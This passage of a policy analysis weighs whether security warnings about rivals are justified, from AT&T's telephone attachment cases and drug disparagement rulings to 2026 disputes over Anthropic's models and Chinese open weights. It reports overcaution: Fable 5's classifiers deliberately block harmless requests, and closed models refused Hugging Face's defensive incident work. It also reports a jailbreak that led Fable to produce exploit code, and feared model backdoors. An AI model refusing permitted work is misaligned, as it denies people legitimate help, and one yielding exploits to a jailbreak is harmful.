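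Asking the buyers would help, but it has Solove's problem. A manager who chose a more expensive American model may mention security because it sounds better than admitting that nobody had tested the alternative. Surveys are more trustworthy when researchers ask what companies did and when, and put the same questions to companies that had never considered a Chinese model.

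## Rulings on whether a security claim was justified

Courts and regulators can sometimes make whoever issued a security warning produce evidence for it, which buyers usually can't do. Their rulings record the claim, the available evidence and how much evidence the court or regulator required. Few of these rulings concern AI. Some of the most detailed concern the American telephone network, which AT&T spent decades protecting from other companies' equipment.

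### Attachments to the telephone network

In the mid-twentieth century, AT&T and its Bell System companies ran most American telephone service and supplied the telephones. Their tariffs, the terms of service they filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach any device "not furnished by the telephone company". The companies claimed the right to disconnect anyone who did.

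The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the caller. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. Some distributors stopped selling it after the telephone companies told sellers and users that the tariffs prohibited it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, and the FCC rejected the complaint seven years later.

The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage to the network. The telephone companies claimed only one physical effect, that such a clumsy device would leave more telephones off the hook, and the FCC called this "largely conjectural". But when a caller pressed the cup to their face for privacy, the person at the other end heard a fainter, less clear voice. The FCC treated this as harm to the telephone system and let the ban stand.

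The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). Judge David Bazelon found no evidence that the Hush-a-Phone affected anyone except the two people on the call. AT&T also did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice about as much and possibly more. Bazelon ruled that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

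The comparison with a cupped hand was an early test of marginal risk. Bazelon also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

The FCC then told AT&T to allow harmless devices. AT&T rewrote its tariff but kept a ban on devices that connected the telephone network to another system. The ban covered the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter had sold since 1959. The device let someone on the telephone talk to someone on a mobile radio when an operator at a radio base station placed a telephone handset in its cradle. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the courts referred the question to the FCC.

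AT&T argued mainly that, because it was responsible for the whole network, it needed absolute control over every part. It also argued that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. A hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did not materially harm the network. He would still have kept the general ban because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

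The commissioners overruled him. In the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), they found that nobody had shown this risk to be substantial, and they struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still block equipment that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards. AT&T may not have known that the Carterfone was harmless, but the commissioners considered that irrelevant because the company had banned the device without regard to its effects.

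AT&T's engineers were probably sincere. In *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, the historian Peter Temin describes a company committee that collected minor hazards and "clothed their fear of the unknown in specific scenarios for disaster". One scenario was that a device might drop a call by opening the line for more than half a second. The committee gave little weight to the equipment that military bases and television networks had already connected, apparently without trouble.

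The committee proposed placing a protective device, supplied by AT&T, between a customer's equipment and the network. The FCC let the new tariff take effect without a formal investigation. AT&T charged for the device, which only customers who bought their equipment elsewhere needed, so the charge raised its rivals' costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense. Temin writes that the devices proved unnecessary within a few years.

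In the mid-1970s the FCC adopted technical standards instead, in a set of rules known as Part 68. A manufacturer could register a type of equipment by showing that it met the standards, and telephone companies then had to let customers connect it. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists the four harms that the standards guarded against:

- electrical hazards to telephone workers
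- damage to telephone companies' equipment
- faults in their billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the user and the person on the other end of the call

The last item is Bazelon's principle written as a rule. The telephone companies' own equipment had to pass the same test as their rivals' equipment. The FCC still used the companies' expertise, basing the first standards largely on their internal ones. A generation later, the FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of criteria with a few pages of principles and left the technical details to an industry council.

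Telephone companies and state regulators had challenged the registration programme in court, arguing that high charges for business equipment kept home service cheap and that competition would end this. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). Judge Widener dissented because the FCC had not properly examined who would pay. He cited state regulators' estimate that consumers would lose $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. He couldn't vouch for the figure, but he was right that equipment that didn't harm the network could still raise some customers' bills.

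Some of AT&T's warnings were right. In 1974 it objected to an answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but according to the History of Computer Communications, the machine had a design fault and could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T also warned that letting MCI, a small company, sell private long-distance lines would threaten AT&T's revenue. Temin writes that regulators saw AT&T's arguments as "self-serving (which they were) and therefore incorrect (which they were not)".

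### Repair restrictions

Many manufacturers of phones, cars and farm machinery similarly say they protect customers by withholding parts, manuals and diagnostic software from independent repair shops, or by gluing components in place. Congress asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look into this, and in its May 2021 report, *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC concluded that there was "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. The report is not a court ruling, and it relied mainly on a 2019 workshop and voluntary submissions from companies, repairers and others.

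The FTC accepted that some of the dangers manufacturers cited were real. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, can catch fire when punctured. But manufacturers offered no facts to show that their authorised technicians were more careful than independent ones. On privacy, the FTC found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data. On cybersecurity, it thought that independent shops with the right parts and information could limit the risks as well as authorised ones.

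A lack of evidence against independent shops does not show that they are safe. For *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry* (2022), Ceci, Stegman and Khan, of the University of Guelph in Canada, took laptops to 16 repair providers, from local shops to national chains, and secretly logged what the technicians did. Technicians at six looked through personal files, and two copied data to another device. The manufacturers were right that repair threatens privacy. But limiting customers to authorised shops would solve the problem only if those shops behaved better, and the manufacturers hadn't shown that.

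### Warnings about rival medicines

In medicine, a regulator has usually tested a rival product before a company warns about it, and European competition authorities have used the results to judge whether such warnings were misleading.

The best-known case involves two drugs developed by Genentech, part of the Swiss group Roche. Roche sold Avastin for cancer, and Novartis sold Lucentis, under licence, for an eye disease that can destroy central vision. Eye doctors found that small doses of Avastin also treated the eye disease, although regulators hadn't authorised it for that use. In Italy an injection of Lucentis cost about €900 and one of Avastin about €80. Roche earned royalties on Lucentis, so it had a reason to discourage doctors from using Avastin instead.

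In 2014 the Italian competition authority fined the two companies more than €180 million in total. It found that they had agreed to spread concern about the safety of using Avastin in the eye. The companies replied that they had a duty to report side effects.

They also had some evidence. A large American trial reported in 2011 that Avastin and Lucentis preserved sight about equally well, but that 24% of patients on Avastin had a serious illness elsewhere in the body within a year, compared with 19% on Lucentis. The researchers doubted that Avastin was the cause, because much of the excess was in conditions that nobody had previously linked to the drug.

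The EU Court of Justice ruled in the case (C-179/16) in January 2018 that companies break competition law if they agree, at a time of scientific uncertainty, to spread misleading information about a rival product's side effects in order to reduce competition. Authorities do not have to prove that sales fell. The information would be misleading if its purpose was to confuse the medicines regulators and make the public overestimate the risk. The judges also noted that only Roche had a legal duty to report Avastin's side effects, so if Novartis helped decide what to say about them, that suggested a purpose other than safety.

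The court left it to the Italian judges to decide whether the information was misleading, and in 2019 Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines.

French authorities and courts have disagreed about a parallel case. In 2020 the French competition authority fined Novartis, Roche and Genentech a total of €444 million for abusing a shared dominant position, in part by disparaging Avastin to doctors and alarming public officials. The Paris Court of Appeal overturned the decision in February 2023, finding that the statements were measured, had enough factual basis and contributed to a debate of general interest. In June 2025 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the appeal court. They disagree largely about how much evidence a company needs before it may raise doubts about a rival product when the science is unsettled.

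The science was more settled in the European Commission's case against Teva, which sold the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. In October 2024 the Commission fined Teva €462.6 million for abusing a dominant position, partly by misusing the patent system and partly by casting doubt on the safety and effectiveness of a cheaper competitor. Teva aimed that campaign at doctors and at the officials who decide which medicines to pay for. Health authorities had already approved the competitor and found it equivalent to Copaxone, so the Commission could compare Teva's claims with the regulators' findings without having to judge the medicine itself. Teva rejected the Commission's findings and said it would appeal.

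### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

In 2026, two American courts reached opposite results on the US Department of Defense's declaration that Anthropic, one of its suppliers, was a supply-chain risk. The declaration came from a customer, but Anthropic's competitors could still gain from it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, although that is not evidence that OpenAI had any part in the decision.

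Most of the public facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Anthropic's terms for military customers ruled out using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted permission for all lawful uses, and on 24 February he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude as a product essential to national security. A company seems unlikely to be both a supply-chain risk and the maker of a product essential to national security.

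Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the written justification later, in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude during military operations and that the model might contain backdoors. The department's record did not explain how. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery, and that the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements in the press.

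Officials had also behaved as if they trusted Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told its chief executive by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Government agencies later worked with the company on its Mythos model.

Hegseth had relied on Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The law requires him to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the department had considered.

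For the free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have. It said that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years, given the company a top-secret clearance and first raised the label after the dispute became public. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation and violated Section 3252, but that the department was free to choose another supplier.

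The case also produced evidence of a chilling effect. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Customers were reacting to Hegseth's announcement, which went further than the law. In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower restriction. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the military.

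The department had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the court that had decided Hush-A-Phone. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk quotes them as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war.

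On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as such a risk.

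| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 and the Constitution | The 2018 supply chain security law |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main question | Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech, and did the company fit the definition? | Did the record support the department's finding of risk? |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2 to 1 |

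The two rulings disagree partly because they applied different laws. A government can punish a company for its speech and still have a record that supports a finding of risk, much as a warning can be both strategic and true. A law that covers "any person" can also apply to a supplier that isn't an enemy. Neither ruling establishes that Claude was dangerous, because judges who defer to the military on security ask only whether its conclusion had enough support.

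The two courts' views of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin thought the department had no real basis for fearing sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought it had ample support. Deference probably explains much of the difference. Judges have reason to defer, since they know little about military systems and a mistaken ruling against the military could lead to deaths. But a supplier can hardly disprove a claim about what it might do in the future, so a very deferential court will seldom reject such a claim.

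On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling remained in force in the meantime.

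### How well the tests fit AI

The outcome of most of these cases depended heavily on who had to prove what. AT&T lost the Carterfone case because it had to show that its ban was necessary, and it couldn't. The Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit because it needed only reasonable support for its judgement.

Carterfone's rule suits products that someone can withdraw. AT&T could disconnect a faulty device, and a regulator can take a medicine off the market, but nobody can recall an AI model's published weights. A court that required proof that a danger was more likely than not would reject a warning with a 30% chance of being right. That is sensible when the danger is a muffled telephone call, but not when a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A standard that required only a possible danger would rule out almost any model, including the warner's own.

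Drug regulators require a newcomer to prove its product safe before anyone can sell it. A competitor that then keeps casting doubt on the approved product can be fined, as Teva was. The United States has no such approval for AI models, so the developer of an open-weight model has no official finding to cite in response to a warning. Approval would also be weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a medicine, because users can change the model by training it further.

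The European test of whether a claim misleads can cover exaggeration as well as outright falsehood, which makes it useful against vaguer scares. But it requires evidence to compare the claim against, and for many AI risks there is little. Competition law also applied to the drug companies only because they had made an agreement or held a dominant position. An AI laboratory acting alone and without market dominance could make a similar claim about a rival without breaking those rules.

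American antitrust law gives people who raise security warnings even more room when they are addressing the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railways over a publicity campaign the railways had run through seemingly independent groups. One of its aims was to stop Pennsylvania from raising its truck weight limits, the kind of rule Stigler studied. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that antitrust law did not forbid a campaign to influence legislation, even a deceptive one meant to hurt competitors. The justices wanted to protect the right to petition the government. As a result, a security scare aimed at Congress will rarely come before a judge as an antitrust case.

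The search for a narrower measure transfers better to AI. A buyer worried about sending data to China can download a Chinese company's model and run it on its own computers instead of using the company's service, so a rule about data could cover the service and leave out the weights. Running the model locally would not remove a backdoor in the weights, so the buyer would have to test for one or limit what the model can access. These precautions don't protect against criminals who download the same model. The possible measures against that risk mostly come before release, such as testing the model or delaying publication.

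Part 68 worked because engineers could define the four harms and check for them with electrical measurements at the point where a device connected to the network. AI has few measurements of that quality, and a model's effects depend on who uses it and for what.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Hush-A-Phone won on appeal almost eight years after filing its complaint, and the French Avastin case was still unresolved nearly five years after the fines. A model like Kimi K3 may have successors within months, so its developer could win such a case after customers had stopped wanting the product. Anthropic obtained a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued in California, but it was an American company with a large legal budget, and the government had posted its reasons on social media. A foreign start-up that lost customers to an anonymous rumour of a ban would have no order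 to challenge.

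## The 2026 fights over AI export limits and Chinese open-weight models

In the AI policy fights of 2026, hardly anyone who issued a security warning had to defend it in court. The public evidence comes from social media posts, open letters, company statements, a leaked bill and many anonymous briefings. Some of the main parties had already accused each other of bad faith in 2025.

### The accusations of 2025

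In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model called R1. Two months later, OpenAI sent the White House a proposal for the administration's forthcoming national AI plan. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and warned that the Chinese government could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI wanted the countries with the freest access to American chips to ban Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. After press reports called this a request for a ban, OpenAI said it was not advocating restrictions on people who use models like DeepSeek.

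Part of the warning was sound, because Chinese law can require a company to hand over data. That risk applies to DeepSeek's app but not to its downloaded weights, and OpenAI's proposal did not clearly separate the two. A ban on either would have removed a cheap competitor.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded on X to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his own fear of the technology. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed a California law that spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties.

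The exemption is a good answer for start-ups, but not for a large developer of open models such as Meta. Sacks produced no document showing that Anthropic doubted its own warnings. He also invests in AI companies, so he had an interest in lighter rules.

### The June export order

Anthropic kept warning in 2026, mostly about its own models. It held back Mythos Preview in April, then released two versions of a successor on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

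At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

The department did not publish its legal reasoning, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with no public consultation. It had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but the government had never used export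 controls to limit access to an AI model.

The law fitted the case awkwardly because Fable's customers never receive the model's weights, which are the clearest example of exportable technology. Using a program on someone else's servers has not traditionally counted as an export, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

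Anthropic replied with a marginal risk argument. It reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models and the task, so government testers could check the result.

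On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. In that time Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

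The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. The article also reports that an executive order signed earlier that month had given the government no power to stop a release.

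Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which fed suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, publicly celebrated the order. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so hostility towards Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

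### A costly signal or a miscalculation

Some critics said Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis that found the company had talked about risk far more than OpenAI that year. AI Brief's *FT asks whether Anthropic talked itself into an export ban* (2026) names Sacks and the AI scientist Yann LeCun among those who blamed the company's warnings. The essay *The Munition in Every Press Release* argues that the Commerce Department did not need to invent a dangerous capability because Anthropic had spent years describing one.

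The warnings may have made officials more willing to believe the worst, but nobody has shown that the warnings caused the order. Amazon's report was the immediate trigger, and the company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

The 18 days do not prove that Anthropic was sincere. A company that was only advertising would hardly have wanted to lose its best product, but a loss signals sincerity only when the company chooses it, and Anthropic did not choose the export order. It disputed the danger and worked to have the order lifted.

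Anthropic did choose some other burdens. It set Fable's classifiers to refuse harmless requests, knowing that this would frustrate customers. Days before the order, Amodei had also written that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, including Anthropic's own. But he had asked for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and a letter with no published standard did not provide them.

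Anthropic's behavior after June is more informative. Suppose a warning brings a cynical company $100 million in publicity but has a 5% chance of provoking an order that costs it $1 billion. The expected cost is $50 million, so the warning is profitable. If the company then suffers such an order and raises its estimate to 20%, the expected cost becomes $200 million, and it would stop issuing warnings. In July, however, Amodei repeated his warnings about misuse and asked the government to make testing mandatory.

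This is some evidence of sincerity, though the order may have cost Anthropic little. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that Anthropic was including its most expensive model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, so the order shortened a period when the company was probably losing money on the model. Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, so the warning may still have been profitable overall despite 18 days of lost sales.

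Anthropic's warnings also did not protect the closed laboratories as a group, as a scare about a rival might have. The order had raised the regulatory risk of buying closed American models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that customers "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research organisation, thought buyers would now expect the same of future models from OpenAI and Google, which he called "a big advantage to open models".

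### Kimi K3 and the four abandoned plans

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable came back, Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It conceded that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *On Kimi K3*, a newsletter essay from the following days, notes that Moonshot's launch material had almost nothing about risks. The company had also not submitted the model for the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

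Sacks, who had by then left his White House post to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, was among the first to raise an alarm. He called K3's results "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His remedy was lighter regulation of American companies. The warning suited his existing position, though it was not a security scare about a rival's product. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects essay on K3, thinks that model makers have an incentive to hype their models' capabilities and that competitors have an incentive to hype the risks.

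On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* relies on anonymous sources close to the administration, who described four plans from the previous year:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories.
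- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four plans. The hosting plan would have worked as a ban without being called one, since no cloud company can guarantee that any software is secure. The plans also show that some officials wanted restrictions well before K3, but not who gave them the idea.

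### What Dean Ball wrote

Ball posted about K3 before the Axios report appeared. He had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and by July 2026 was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. His post contained six numbered observations, and most of the argument since has been about the fifth.

In his fifth observation, which he presented as a guess, Ball wrote that the administration could "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Soft law is guidance that has influence without being binding. His example was a Federal Reserve warning about backdoors, which he wrote "needn't be that well justified." The aim would be to make every regulated company back off without frightening the big cloud providers, because start-ups would otherwise turn to less reliable hosts. Ball called this "a happy middle ground" and wrote, "I'd assume they will do some version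 of this."

Reporters and commentators disagreed about whether Ball's statement was a prediction or a proposal. The it-daily article *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3* treats it as a demand, while Stout reads it as a prediction. Ball said it was a prediction, not a policy proposal, according to a Business Insider report that the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) summarised.

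Ball's wording gives both sides some support. The opening and closing phrases read like a forecast. But he also wrote that the administration would "realize" that this was its best strategy, which implies that it was. His advice about what "you probably don't want" to do also sounds like guidance on carrying out the plan. *On Kimi K3*, which strongly defends Ball, concedes that the post was "also a subtle hint".

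The rest of the post supports Ball's explanation. He wrote that he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of marginal risk, and that such models make the world a bit more dangerous, but not enough for most people to notice. Someone trying to frighten buyers would be unlikely to include that. In a later exchange with Sacks, he complained that several departments had blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, "citing ill-justified claims of danger". He also pointed to his record of supporting open models, and said that the best ones would eventually be too dangerous to publish but were not yet.

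Ball was most likely predicting what the government would do and judging that it would work, not endorsing it. His remark is weaker evidence against OpenAI than his critics thought, since he was not announcing company policy. But it is good evidence about the method, because it shows that a former White House adviser thought the government could scare off regulated companies with a poorly supported claim. An official advisory about Chinese backdoors would now be harder to believe even if it were accurate.

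Sacks replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool" should be unacceptable. He claimed that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, and that they had "laid their cards on the table". One executive's post isn't enough to establish what two companies want, and Ball had never worked for Anthropic. Sacks was right that regulators should rely on facts and evidence, but that principle also applied to the June order against Anthropic, which he had defended while the facts were still in dispute.

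Emil Michael, whose Pentagon memo had raised the possibility of backdoors in Claude without explaining how, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI. Michael said Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models, in a law that allowed exceptions.

Ball's forecast soon looked accurate. One of Axios' anonymous sources described a push inside the government to highlight possible backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. Another spoke of purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies that used the models. Neither source said whether this began before or after Ball's post.

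### From danger to theft

On 22 July the administration changed its main complaint. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He said Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had accessed restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

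A claim of theft is easier to check than a vague warning of danger, because Anthropic would have records of the accounts and the questions they sent. The company had already reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, so distilling Fable probably can't account for most of K3's abilities. Ball thought distillation could not explain away the model's performance. *On Kimi K3* described distillation as clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story".

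The accusation also had little to do with open weights. Stout argues that, even by the government's account, the harm came from smuggled chips and fraudulent access to a closed lab's service. He thinks restricting open models in response would shield closed labs from the consequences of their own poor security.

Hugging Face's experience that month showed how a ban might hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Uren opposed an outright ban for reasons like this, but he also expected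 open models to become capable of similar attacks before long. He reported that Beijing was considering export limits of its own, which suggests that not all worry about open weights comes from American companies protecting their sales.

### The industry letter of 24 July

Microsoft organised the letter in favour of open weights, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies among the letter's signers. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suspected that business interests motivated much of the language about democracy and American leadership.

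| Signer | What it sells | What it might lose from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Buyers who run downloadable models themselves, just as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on its chips |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud computing, among other things | Fees from customers who run Chinese models on their machines |
| Replit | Software tools built on other companies' models | A cheap supplier that puts pressure on the others' prices |
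| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Few sales, but possibly its freedom to release models without official approval |

Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" that everyone would welcome. Amazon had conflicting interests because it had invested in Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. A ban would probably have increased its sales, so opposing one looks like a sacrifice. But it signed late, after most of the industry, and the government had recently slowed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. When journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban the day before the letter came out, he said the company believed in access but avoided saying outright that he opposed a ban. Signing a popular letter is easy, so the signature is weak evidence of what OpenAI said to officials in private.

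The signers also gave a security warning, writing that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support. But the signers, like many who warn about open models, gave no measurement of how often either kind of model fails.

They also asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation. OpenAI had warned against distillation, and it could sign the letter without contradicting itself only because the letter did not define the difference between the two.

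### Amodei's three requests

Anthropic did not sign. In a reply published on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. His second was that criminals would misuse powerful models. He argued that a ban on American businesses would not address either fear, because such a government could keep its model secret and the criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

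He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The strongest criticism is that chip limits and a crackdown on distillation would handicap open models without banning them. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so limits on chips would slow their development. Amodei acknowledged this when he wrote that such limits would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a cheap way for a smaller laboratory to catch up. It is reasonable to fear that a crackdown would also penalize independent developers, because it is hard to prove that a model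 was not trained this way.

The tests could matter most, because a closed model could pass while an open-weight model with equal abilities fails. Anthropic was able to sell Fable 5 to the public because its safeguards were strong, even though it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards in this way. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly remove them from open-weight models, so a sensible tester would have to judge such a model without them.

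Amodei could fairly answer that the result is unequal because the dangers are unequal. As Carpenter argued about drug regulation, a rule that suits a company is not proof of capture. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and the tests would apply to Anthropic too. He thought testing should decide whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research on making them safer.

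He disagreed with the letter partly because of biology. He thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. That seems a stronger reason to doubt the letter's claim that openness helps defenders than anything he said about cybersecurity, where Hugging Face had just used an open model for defence. But this too was a judgement without test results, and he called it only "at least as likely" as the signers' view.

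Lambert, who opposes restrictions, is closer to Amodei than the public quarrel suggests. He thinks it is safest if the best models are closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and he wants testers who are independent of the companies with the most money at stake. The two men differ mainly on whether the government should be able to hold back an open model that fails testing. The critics' suspicion would carry much more weight if the companies wrote the tests themselves.

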